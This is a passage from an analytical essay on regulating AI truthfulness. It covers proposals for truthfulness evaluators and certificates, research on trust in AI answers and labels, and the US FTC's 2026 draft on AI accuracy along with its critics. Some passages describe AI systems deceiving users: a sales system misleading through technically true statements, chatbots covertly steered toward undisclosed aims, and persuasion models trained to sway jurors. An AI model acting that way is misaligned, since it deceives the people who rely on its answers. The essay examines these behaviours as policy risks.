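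If it did happen, accountability wouldn't help much. Developers can appeal against a ruling on a statement, but nobody would have ruled on a hidden weakness in a program. To find it, people would have to test the software and inspect the AI system itself.

### An evaluator for every camp

The reader who imagined AI systems recommending leeches saw a use for biased evaluators. If every major set of beliefs had its own evaluator, you could tell from a certificate which beliefs an AI system's answers reflected. An atheist and a Catholic could each choose a suitable system without having to accept the other's evaluator.

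Another participant worried that this would divide the internet into separate regimes of censorship and propaganda. The participant conceded that several such regimes are better than one, but thought it would be best to have none. The paper's side replied that standards could be voluntary, and people could choose whether to use a certified system and which evaluator to rely on. Standards could also vary with the job, with stricter rules for AI that helps assess the safety of nuclear weapons than for AI that helps philosophers with thought experiments.

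Choice protects people from an evaluator that abuses its position, because they can leave. The worried participant answered that choice alone could still divide the public, even if governments stayed out of it. There would be a complete set of AI tools for each major ideology, but not for every combination of views. Most people don't entirely agree with any major ideology, so they would have to put up with some propaganda they disliked.

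Grokipedia is an early sign of this. The encyclopedia uses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, to generate and verify its articles, and Musk presented it as a response to what he sees as Wikipedia's political bias. A commentary published by Trinity College Dublin argues that he is right about the bias but that his alternative will be no better. One rival encyclopedia is far from a divided internet, and readers can compare it with Wikipedia. But it suggests that when people distrust an evaluator, some will build another with a different slant instead of reforming the old one.

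Rival evaluators would also produce useful information when they agree. If evaluators from opposing camps all approve a claim about a drug, a patient has better reason to believe it than if only one did. The camps are likely to agree on most claims about drugs, car brakes and train times. A voluntary system could therefore require every evaluator to publish its rulings in a common format, so that anyone could find the claims they all accept.

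The worried participant preferred to ban or regulate persuasion tools, AI systems trained to change people's minds, especially on politics. Regulators would examine what a system's training rewards, not whether its statements are true, so they would need no official view of the truth. This approach would directly cover the courtroom models that Wei and colleagues trained to sway a juror. It would be harder to apply to a shopping assistant, because helping customers and persuading them to buy often lead to the same sale.

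### Rules that would come anyway

All these safeguards cost money and could fail, so a critic might prefer no evaluator at all. Evans and colleagues answer that this may not be an option, because some regulation will probably come anyway. Rules written in a hurry after a scandal are unlikely to include hearings, appeals and rival evaluators.

*AMA on Truthful AI* gives some reasons to expect regulation. Existing laws may handle new kinds of AI deception badly, since the falsehoods might be different for each person, or nobody behind the system might have intended to deceive. If victims struggle to sue under the old laws, pressure for new ones will grow. The European Union was already working on its AI Act in 2021, and the draft contained passages that could set precedents for truthfulness.

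However, one of the replies in *AMA on Truthful AI* pointed out a gap in the argument. Even if rules on AI in general are certain to come, rules on truthfulness in particular may not be. People who start discussing a neglected subject may bring about rules that would not otherwise have existed. The prediction has held up reasonably well since then, as American officials have turned their attention to AI accuracy, but it was less certain in 2021 than the phrase "regulation by default" suggests.

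The value of careful design depends on how much it improves on the default, and the questioner in that session guessed that rules inspired by the paper would be mostly "not that different". To use invented figures, if there is a 70% chance of truthfulness rules without early work on design, and a 20% chance that such rules turn into censorship, the overall risk of censorship is 14%. If early work raises the chance of rules to 80% but halves the chance that they go wrong, the overall risk falls to 8%. If rules are still 80% likely but the chance that they go wrong only falls to 18%, the overall risk is 14.4%. So if the questioner is right, early work could slightly increase the risk of censorship.

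The questioner had also asked how to tell whether politicians and chief executives inspired by the paper would put more pressure on AI systems to believe or say false things. A respondent replied that the paper was mainly for researchers who would study the trade-offs beforehand, not for politicians and chief executives. The respondent expected those leaders to start looking for advice within several years, once AI falsehoods became a practical problem, and wanted their advisers to understand the trade-offs by then. The questioner found this very helpful and basically endorsed the plan.

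The same respondent placed the burden of proof on anyone who opposes fixing a problem because of possible side effects. That rule is sensible for most problems, but Justice Kennedy would not have accepted it for speech. In the tradition he described, a government that wants the power to punish falsehoods must first justify it.

### Designs without a central judge

Since 2021, other researchers have proposed ways to make AI more truthful that give less power to a single evaluator. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) would give companies that provide language models a duty to reduce "careless speech" and align their models with truth "through open, democratic processes".

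In a talk for the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, Wachter warned that the subtle errors that make up careless speech could add up over time, degrading knowledge and making it more uniform. This is close to the fear of ossification, but an error can become entrenched without an official evaluator if millions of people get the same slightly wrong answer from the same few models. A critic who opposes truthfulness standards because they entrench mistakes therefore has to show that the standards would entrench more mistakes than unregulated AI does.

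Wachter and colleagues looked for duties to tell the truth in European human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and two liability directives, and found only limited ones that apply to particular sectors. Even a broad law on AI had not created a general duty of truthfulness, which supports the doubt that such rules were inevitable. Wachter and colleagues propose developing a new duty from those that already exist in science, education, archives and libraries. They also draw on a German case in which Google was liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

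Duties like a librarian's mostly require care and don't depend on a list of approved facts. A provider could meet some of the new duty by building fact-checking and confidence scores into its system's answers, as a University of Oxford press release (2024) suggests. If courts enforced the duty, developers would get hearings, published reasons and appeals without a new institution, which answers much of the worry about a politically appointed truth agency.

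It is a weaker answer to Kennedy, because a general duty to tell the truth, unlike defamation law, could apply when nobody's reputation has suffered. Democratic processes don't solve the leeches problem either, since a sixteenth-century public would have endorsed leeches. And Wachter describes the goal as "public governance of truth in LLMs", which is the kind of language a critic of truth ministries would expect.

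Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the 2021 paper with Evans, has since worked on tools that cannot forbid anything. *Design Sketches* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes five technologies that could help people work out what to trust. In *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026), Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut hope that if trustworthiness becomes easier to track, "we might end up in an equilibrium which rewards honesty".

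One of the tools would attach notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet, using context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. Another, which *Design sketches for a more sensible world* calls rhetoric highlighting, would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. It could therefore address half-truths, which the 2021 standard does not cover. Deciding that a true sentence misleads people takes even more judgement than deciding that a sentence is false, so it would be alarming to give this job to a body that could issue fines, but much less so to give it to a tool that readers can switch off.

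A third tool would track how reliable public figures, organisations and media outlets are. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI System Reliability Tracking*, a summary of the proposal, the tool would check their factual claims against sources, their predictions against outcomes and their promises against what they delivered. Each would get a separate record for each topic instead of an overall reputation score, so an economist who is excellent on inflation would not get undeserved credit on vaccines. People who make bold claims often face no consequences when they turn out to be wrong.

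Such a tracker could also record how often later evidence contradicted an official evaluator's rulings, and which side the errors helped. The percentage Evans wanted would then come from people the evaluator doesn't appoint.

These tools still require someone, or some AI system, to judge contested claims, so the early steps of the Ministry of Truth objection still apply to them. They weaken the last step, because a biased note leaves the original statement in place and people can install a different tool. That protection would shrink if one company built its own tracker into every phone. Notes that need the approval of a large proportion of readers may also favour the majority. Requiring approval from readers who usually disagree with each other would help, but it would leave many of the most divisive claims without a note.

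The tracker would be most reliable on predictions and promises, because later events show whether they were fulfilled. When it checks claims against sources, it will inherit the sources' biases, as Wikipedia does. None of these tools can stop a false statement, so they help only people who pay attention to them. A shopper who never looks up the hat seller's record will hear the same false claim about sunlight as before.

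## Whether official approval makes AI errors more dangerous

An official certificate on the screen can help even people who never look anything up, because it reassures them, but that reassurance is a problem if the certified system is wrong. The commenter who warned of "prestigious Ministries of Truth" thought people would soon learn to distrust ordinary AI systems but would believe certified ones even when they repeated an official falsehood. Defenders of truthfulness standards also expect certificates to increase trust, but the two sides disagree about whether that would be good.

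### Fewer falsehoods, more belief

A false answer does harm mainly when somebody believes it, so the commenter's argument comes down to a multiplication:

believed falsehoods = share of answers that are false × share of answers that people believe

Suppose uncertified systems get 10% of their answers wrong and people believe 20% of what they read, accepting false answers as readily as true ones. Believed falsehoods are then 2% of all answers. If certification cuts the error rate to 2% but raises belief to 90%, believed falsehoods fall only to 1.8%, even though the systems make a fifth as many errors.

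On subjects where the evaluator is biased, certified systems repeat its mistakes. If the error rate on those subjects stays at 10% while belief rises to 90%, believed falsehoods rise from 2% to 9% of answers on those subjects. Once such subjects make up about 3% of all answers, certification increases the total number of believed falsehoods.

These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the true answers. If people believe 20% of answers, the true answers they accept make up 18% of the total, and the true answers they reject make up 72%. Evans and colleagues consider this a serious harm of distrust, since people who can't tell truths from falsehoods can only protect themselves by rejecting both. Even on the biased subjects, certification raises believed truths from 18% to 81% of answers, which is nine extra truths for each extra falsehood. This is beneficial overall unless a false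 belief does more than nine times as much harm as a true one does good. False beliefs about houseplants probably aren't that harmful, but a falsehood that a government wants voters to believe easily could be.

### Would people distrust AI anyway?

In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a commenter asked how to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of increased trust. Owain Evans replied that the prediction of widespread distrust seemed overconfident. He expected some people to find AI text convincing because of its style, which a system could adapt to seem witty, clear or brilliant to each reader. Others would not know that an AI had written it. An AI charlatan could also make a claim look popular with people the reader already trusts. The commenter agreed with all these points.

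That was a bigger concession than it may have seemed, because the result depends heavily on how much people trust AI to begin with. The table gives believed falsehoods as a share of all answers, assuming that people believe 90% of certified answers:

| | People believe 20% of uncertified answers | People believe 70% of uncertified answers |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Certification, unbiased evaluator | 1.8% | 1.8% |
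| Certification, biased evaluator | 9.0% | 9.0% |

In the right-hand column, the evaluator would have to be biased on about 72% of answers before certification increased the total.

The best recent evidence suggests that the right-hand column is closer to the truth. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, or a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63. They rated the medical answers a little lower than the others, but were not very suspicious of any.

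People might be more careful when they are about to take the drug than when they are rating a screenshot, where a mistake has no consequences. There is also some evidence that people trust information less when they think it comes from AI. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found this on average among 4,927 people, representative of American adults, who were given identical information as either AI answers or ordinary search results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a similar effect in a representative British sample. But trusting AI somewhat less than a search engine is very different from dismissing it. In Li and Aral's sample, 85% had used generative AI, and 63% of those had used it to look for information.

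So the commenter was probably wrong that certification would do little good on ordinary subjects. The worry about biased subjects still applies, although a rise from 7% to 9% is much less alarming than one from 2% to 9%.

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought it was usually better to fix a problem and then deal with any complacency that follows. But we can't use that rule to predict how complacent people will become, and in the left-hand column the extra trust cancels nearly all the gain.

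Evans and colleagues accept that more trust could bring rare but large harms. A patient who would once have asked a pharmacist might instead trust a certified system that suggests the wrong dose. They still expect less harm overall, because many small harms can outweigh a few large ones, and they want extra safeguards or independent checks when the stakes are high. They also point out that the alternative, having users verify every important statement themselves, takes more work as AI systems say more.

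The paper's critic thinks trusting AI too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little because the mistake can last. A company that refuses to use reliable AI loses money and so has a reason to change its mind, while one that trusts a subtly misleading system may never discover its mistake. This argument is good when errors stay hidden but weaker when customers soon discover them.

### Misleading people without lying

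Extra trust would do more harm if, as the critic suspects, systems barred from plain lies turn to other ways of misleading people. A sales system could truthfully tell a shopper that lifeguards often choose a certain hat, predicting that she will conclude it blocks ultraviolet light. The system would keep its certificate because it said nothing false, and the certificate would make her less likely to question her conclusion.

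This doesn't show that a standard would make things worse, because if subtle methods simply worked better, a system would use them with or without a standard. The critic's argument works only if plain lies are quicker to produce but easier to notice. For example, suppose a lie takes ten seconds and shoppers catch one in three, while a misleading story takes ten minutes and they catch one in fifty. Without a standard, systems would mostly lie and shoppers would learn to be wary, but a standard would lead systems to tell misleading stories instead and shoppers to relax. The critic considers this possible but not probable.

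Official approval could even make AI errors less dangerous. Users who notice that a system misleads them without ever lying may learn a useful lesson before more capable systems arrive. The critic doubts that most people would learn it on their own, and suggests letting users experience a standard's failures when the stakes are low.

Some evidence supports that suggestion. When Warren and colleagues told people that an answer was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale among those who had seen some indication of its confidence. But these were plain errors, which a certified system would seldom make, and nobody tells the shopper that the remark about lifeguards was misleading.

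The commenter's argument also assumes that distrust protects people, and it may not protect them much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did not measurably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People can therefore say they trust a system less and still be influenced by it, though advice about a quarrel is different from a factual claim, and a larger fall in trust might have had more effect.

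The wording of a warning seems to matter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), talking to a persuasive chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100. With a label identifying the chatbot as AI, the rise was 13.1 points, although nearly 98% of participants who saw the label remembered it. But telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced the chatbot's effect. A certificate for a sales system might therefore do less harm if it also had to state that the system is meant to sell.

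### What a missing label implies

Official judgments can also change how people see statements that nobody has checked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the twelve false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines received an average accuracy rating of 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the other group, the average was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for those without one. Some readers apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign of approval. When asked, 21.5% of participants said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines.

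A second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political news, used a more obvious "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. It found larger effects:

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps in use | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Left unstamped while others had stamps | 36.2% |

The stamps still did more good than harm, since average willingness to share a false headline fell to about 21%. If these percentages held, the benefit would disappear once the stamps covered less than about a third of the false headlines. The percentages would probably change somewhat, because readers who know that fact-checkers have checked few headlines should infer less from a missing stamp. Participants here had been told that 75% of the headlines had been checked.

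An adjudicator of AI statements would rule on a tiny fraction of them, so users might conclude that everything it had not condemned was fine. Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to stamp "TRUE" on headlines that had been checked and found true. The extra belief in unstamped headlines then disappeared, and even reversed slightly. A certifier could do something similar by listing the subjects it had tested and having the system tell users when a question fell outside them.

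In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments in which a certification label made people trust an AI system more and intend to use it more. Seeing a labelled system also made them trust unlabelled ones less. This puts pressure on developers to seek certification even when the standard is voluntary, because a developer who rejects a biased evaluator's certificate could lose customers even if its system is more accurate.

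However, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that people were not suspicious of unlabelled products. Its 100 participants rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants without a label about the same as those with a middling one.

### How much a certificate is worth

Other experiments suggest that a certificate would raise trust by much less than the jump from 20% to 90%. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an automated adviser or a human one. Telling them that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser, or that mathematicians had proved it would respect their preferences, made almost no difference to their trust, but learning whether the investment had succeeded made a large difference.

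*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes the study closest to the commenter's worry, in which people used a certified AI system that made mistakes. The 644 participants worked with a system that identified bacterial infestations. Before they used it, certification raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and made people slightly less vigilant. Afterward, the system's reliability mattered most, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did.

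That is a rise in trust of about 11%. If belief rose in the same proportion, from 70% of answers to about 77%, certification would cut believed falsehoods from 7.0% to 1.5% on ordinary subjects and raise them to 7.7% on biased ones. This is only a rough guide, because a trust rating is not the same as the share of answers believed. The certificate's influence might also last much longer on a claim about minimum wages, because users could not find out how reliable the answer was, as they could with the bacteria system.

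An official seal may barely change trust on average but still change it a lot for some people. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, but that people who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the system more. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study, found that responsible authorities and personal experience were the two biggest sources of trust. A government's certificate might therefore raise trust only a little among people who dislike that government but a lot among its supporters, who may also be the least likely to question an official falsehood.

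A certificate could also be persuasive without being informative. Li and Aral found that adding references made people trust AI answers more, and that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 for accuracy and answers marked low-confidence 3.62, so the marking affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

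None of these experiments tested a chatbot carrying a government's truthfulness certificate, which is the case that matters most here. They also did not test whether people believe an official falsehood more readily when a certified system repeats it, or whether they stop checking other sources. A useful experiment would give everyone the same chatbot but vary whether it carried a government certificate, an independent one or none. The chatbot would give some true answers, some ordinary errors and some errors that a government might favour, and participants could look things up before deciding what to believe. The researchers would also need to compare the government's supporters with its opponents.

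Even this would probably understate the effect of a well-established certificate, because people are likely to believe an evaluator with a good ten-year record more readily than one they have just heard of.

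## The objection in use: US rules on AI accuracy, 2025 and 2026

The US government does not certify chatbots as truthful, but in July 2025 it set truthfulness terms for the AI it buys. A year later, its consumer protection agency proposed to police the accuracy of AI sold to everyone else. Critics on the left and the free-market right replied that the agency was making itself an arbiter of truth.

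### What the government will buy

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet two principles. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle forbids slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

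The truth-seeking principle closely resembles the proposals of Evans and colleagues, and includes a rough version of their caveat rule. Neutrality is harder to judge. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital rights groups, pointed out that Trump had listed ideas he objected to, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Researchers disagree about whether unconscious bias affects hiring, which is partly a question of fact. A model that sets out the evidence for such an effect could be following the truth-seeking principle, and the official who bought it could still consider the answer dogmatic.

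In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, told agencies to apply the order by writing its two principles into contracts and collecting documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model and its limits. Users also needed a way to report bad answers. The order allows a vendor to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's input. Officials can therefore check compliance mostly by reading documents, without ruling on individual answers. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for the system's removal.

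A company that dislikes these terms can refuse to sell to the government and leave its chatbot as it is. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which opposed what came next, concede that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases, since a government can generally choose which speech to endorse. The order could still affect the public, because a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model might sell everyone the government's version. Trump wrote in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

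### The order on state laws

That hesitation lasted less than five months. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage states from regulating AI on their own. In it, he objected to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. His main example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which he thought might "force AI models to produce false results".

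The Colorado law on discrimination required companies to avoid AI outputs that put some group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. Trump gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when such laws would conflict with the federal ban on deceiving customers.

The deadline passed in March 2026 without a statement. In May, weeks before Colorado's law would have taken effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one that relies more on disclosure, according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Arnold & Porter. On July 1, the FTC released a draft that criticised the new law as well. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that some observers had assumed the FTC would let the matter drop after Colorado replaced its law.

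The draft is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on July 7 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (91 Fed. Reg. 41,638). In a policy statement, an agency explains how it interprets a law it already enforces, without creating new law. This one concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

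### How steering becomes deception

The Commission starts from what AI companies tell their customers, quoting marketing such as the description of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". It also finds implied promises. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that commented on the draft, quotes a passage in which the Commission calls truth and accuracy "in many cases implicit objectives" of what people ask AI to do. This seems right for simple questions, since someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants the correct figure without having to say so.

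Users then rely on these promises. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the Commission says people accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90% of the time.

Deception occurs when a company steers its system towards some other aim without saying so. Suppose the owners of a travel chatbot want people to fly less, and quietly train it to favour trains. When a user asks for the quickest way from Chicago to Denver, it recommends the train, which takes about 18 hours. The FTC's usual test for deception has three parts: the company says, omits or does something likely to mislead, the customer is acting reasonably, and the matter is important enough to affect what the customer does. In the Commission's view, hidden steering would generally meet all three.

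The company's reason for steering makes no difference. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by lawyers at Covington, lists ideological goals, political or public pressure, and the wish to avoid liability under state law as possible reasons. A company can therefore deceive its customers even when it steers because a state requires it to.

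But the company can avoid the problem by telling users. A notice on the travel chatbot's opening screen that it favours low-carbon travel might be enough. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, explains that a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect. A notice that users see once might also fail if later advertising gives them the opposite impression.

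The Commission does not object to ordinary mistakes. If the travel chatbot recommended the train because it had misread a timetable, that would be a hallucination, an error caused by the limits of the technology. A company could get into trouble over such errors only for understating how often they happen. The Commission also accepts blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks.

### Colorado and the hiring tool

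An invented case illustrates the Commission's Colorado example. An employer asks an AI system to rank 200 applicants by how well they are likely to do the job, and the ranking puts few women near the top. The developer worries that Colorado could hold it liable if the employer uses this ranking, so it adjusts the system to move more women up. The employer asked for the best prediction but, in the Commission's view, has unknowingly received something else.

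Under the draft, the developer could not use Colorado's law as a defense. The Commission also suggests that a state law has no force to the extent that it requires a company to deceive its customers, because it conflicts with a federal law against deception. Lawyers call this implied preemption.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, disputes the premise. EPIC argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that companies that ignore such laws are more likely to be deceiving people. It also argues that only Congress can displace state laws in this way, and that Congress has so far declined to do so. This argument is mostly about who makes the law, and it would apply even if the FTC were an excellent judge of accuracy.

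The developer could also obey both governments simply by adjusting the ranking and telling the employer. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a free-market research centre, says it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act as well. The Commission could answer that developers under pressure from a state will often adjust their systems in ways that are hard to describe to customers, and Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts a similar argument. That difficulty may be real, but it is a reason to make disclosure easier and only a weak reason to cancel the state's law.

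In the hiring example, the Commission assumes that the first ranking was accurate and the second distorted. But if the system learned from the records of a company that rarely promoted women, the first ranking might underrate women, and the adjustment might make it more accurate. To find out, somebody would have to compare both rankings with how well people did the job. This can take years, and employers and courts may disagree about what doing well means.

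### Hidden aims or false statements?

The FTC's best answer to the Ministry of Truth objection is that it would ask whether a company hid an aim from customers, and would not rule on what is true. A company can hide an aim whether its chatbot's answers are true or false. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to argue something similar, that it targets misleading commercial statements and leaves editorial judgement alone.

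This is a serious answer, and it has the same advantage as policing honesty instead of truthfulness. The Commission only has to compare what the company tells customers about its chatbot with what it has trained or instructed the chatbot to do. If the travel company wrote "always recommend the train" in an internal memo, the Commission can prove its case without checking whether the train is the best option.

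The answer works less well when a company says it was aiming for accuracy. A developer might find that its model repeats an old, one-sided account of a colonial war, and retrain it on newer scholarship. The developer thinks it has corrected an error, but an official might think it has introduced an ideology. They can agree about what the developer did and about every document in its files, and still disagree about whether it steered the model away from the truth. Settling this requires deciding which history is more accurate.

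The Commission worries about a similar case, in which a company secretly trains a model to distort facts "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices'". Some developers might falsify history for such reasons. After Google's image generator drew racially diverse Vikings and American founders in 2024, few people defended the results as accurate. But calling an answer distorted requires a judgement about what the undistorted answer would have been.

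Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that no such undistorted version exists, so the FTC cannot tell a developer to return to one. A language model that has only learned to predict text is not much use for answering questions and may ramble. Developers make it useful through further training in which people judge which answers are better, and those judgements reflect their values. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, also complains that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

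This is correct about models as a whole, but it doesn't excuse a chatbot's false claim that the train to Denver is quicker than the plane. Public Knowledge and its allies accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, and that accuracy has a clear meaning for some other systems, such as one that diagnoses disease from scans and can be checked against known results. They think the term becomes vaguer for systems that judge job applicants, and incoherent for the overall behaviour of a chatbot. The reply from narrow scope would make roughly this distinction, but the Commission's draft does not.

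A rule could focus much more closely on hidden aims. The three groups suggest that the government might lawfully require companies to publish their system prompts, which already exist. Publishing them wouldn't require anyone to take a side, and users could see that the travel chatbot had instructions to favour trains. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts. But a company can also steer a model through training, which leaves nothing in the prompt, and a legal duty to publish prompts might encourage companies to do this more.

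### Critics with different politics

In their comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF write that the proposal would make the Commission "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". They quote the warning in *Alvarez*, the case about a false claim to a medal, that a general interest in truthful speech would give the government "a broad censorial power".

They also ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, where hardly anyone would call it consumer protection. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that readers rely on this. Any paper that puts an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy must then change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer, and the agency decides whether the disclaimer is good enough.

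The comparison with newspapers is persuasive, but it has limits. Most readers know that newspapers have politics, and can often name them, but people who ask a chatbot for the quickest route may not know that its owners have other interests. Some AI outputs are also unlike newspaper articles. ACLU (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union's comment, distinguishes uses of AI that count as protected speech from uses that do not. A ranking of job applicants looks more like a measuring instrument than an editorial, so the objection is weaker there than for a chatbot that explains history.

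The Commission also says little about how users would understand a chatbot's aims. Public Knowledge and its allies criticize it for citing no survey or complaint data to show what consumers expect. The 90% figure doesn't show this either, because a person may leave an answer unchecked out of trust, laziness or lack of interest. Warren and colleagues found that people rated wrong chatbot answers almost as accurate as correct ones. This supports the Commission's claim that people are easily misled, but it doesn't show what they believe about the company's motives.

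The three groups say they would object just as strongly if a different administration held the power. A future Commission could decide that a chatbot's treatment of climate science, vaccine safety or American history was a "suppression of accuracy", and demand changes. This is probably the best argument for supporters of the current proposal to consider, because they can accept it without deciding who is right on any of those subjects.

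ICLE reaches a similar conclusion from a very different starting point, since it shares the Commission's dislike of a patchwork of state AI laws and its worry that regulation will slow innovation. But it cites Mill and *Alvarez* against the draft and argues that an allegation of ideological bias cannot by itself justify enforcement against an expressive product. It would limit the FTC to acting against specific false claims in advertising and marketing, the kind of claim at issue in most of the agency's earlier AI cases.

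ICLE also doubts that companies have promised what the Commission thinks they have. OpenAI tells users that "accuracy will never reach 100%", and the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek and Grok all include warnings that answers may be wrong. These warnings are a good reply to the claim that chatbot companies guarantee the truth, but a poor one to the charge of hidden steering. A user who has been warned that the travel chatbot might make mistakes still doesn't know that its owners have trained it to prefer trains.

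ICLE would rely mainly on competition rather than enforcement. When Google's chatbot produced ideologically charged falsehoods, public criticism led the company to revise it quickly. But those errors were easy to see and funny enough to share. A slight, consistent slant in answers about wages would probably attract much less attention, so the Google case is weak evidence that the market would correct it.

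Other critics also come from opposite ends of politics. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the Commission that some state AI laws threaten free speech but urges it to be restrained about its own authority. It is wary of federal regulators "deciding what makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model 'accurate'". Free Press, a left-leaning media reform group, sees the proposal as part of a campaign against diversity programmes. Its policy counsel, Shilpa Jindia, accuses the agency in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* of wanting to "anoint itself judge and jury over AI content".

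So the argument doesn't depend on liking the speech the government wants to restrict. ICLE and Cato have little sympathy for state rules like Colorado's, but they still oppose the federal remedy. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of objectors might suggest, because groups that care a lot about free speech are more likely than others to write to the FTC, and much of what they say is about the US Constitution. The agreement shows that the proposal alarms people who would disagree about most rulings, but it doesn't show that the rulings would be bad.

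They also disagree about what to do instead. EPIC wants to keep the states' laws, while ICLE would like a national framework to replace them. Public Knowledge and its allies would consider some mandatory transparency, but ICLE trusts competition more.

### How the proposal compares with "Truthful AI"

Evans and colleagues wanted public standards that would stop companies from building AI systems that mislead people, but their design has little in common with the Commission's.

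| | Evans and colleagues | The FTC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks the rule | A statement that was probably false, if an AI system could have recognised this | Steering towards an aim that users would not expect, without telling them |
| Ordinary errors | Covered if an AI system could have avoided them | Mostly exempt |
| Contested claims | Allowed with a caveat about the claim | Exposed to challenge if the company seems to have an ideological aim |
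| Way of judging | Scores for separate claims, with rulings open to revision | The FTC's general test for deception |
| Who decides | Evaluators, possibly several, with hearings and appeals | One national agency, subject to the courts |

A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose could break the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed, because a competent system would have avoided the error. The Commission would treat the same answer as a hallucination and take no action, unless the company had exaggerated the chatbot's reliability. Evans and colleagues worried most about falsehoods that nobody intends but that training selects because they work. The Commission's proposal might miss many of these too, since it mainly targets deliberate choices by developers. A lawyer could argue that rewarding a chatbot for sales is such a choice, but the draft's examples suggest a different focus.

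They point towards the most contested subjects. Besides "historical injustices", the Commission warns that companies might put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Evans and colleagues advise beginning with severe falsehoods. If the Commission had followed that advice, it might have started with chatbots that invent discounts or misstate what a product contains.

Disclosure also differs from a caveat because it describes the company, not the claim. A developer that thinks its account of a colonial war is the accurate one would have to either announce that it puts some other aim ahead of accuracy, which it doesn't believe, or defend its view of history to the Commission. Public Knowledge and its allies compare the announcement to a forced profession of belief.

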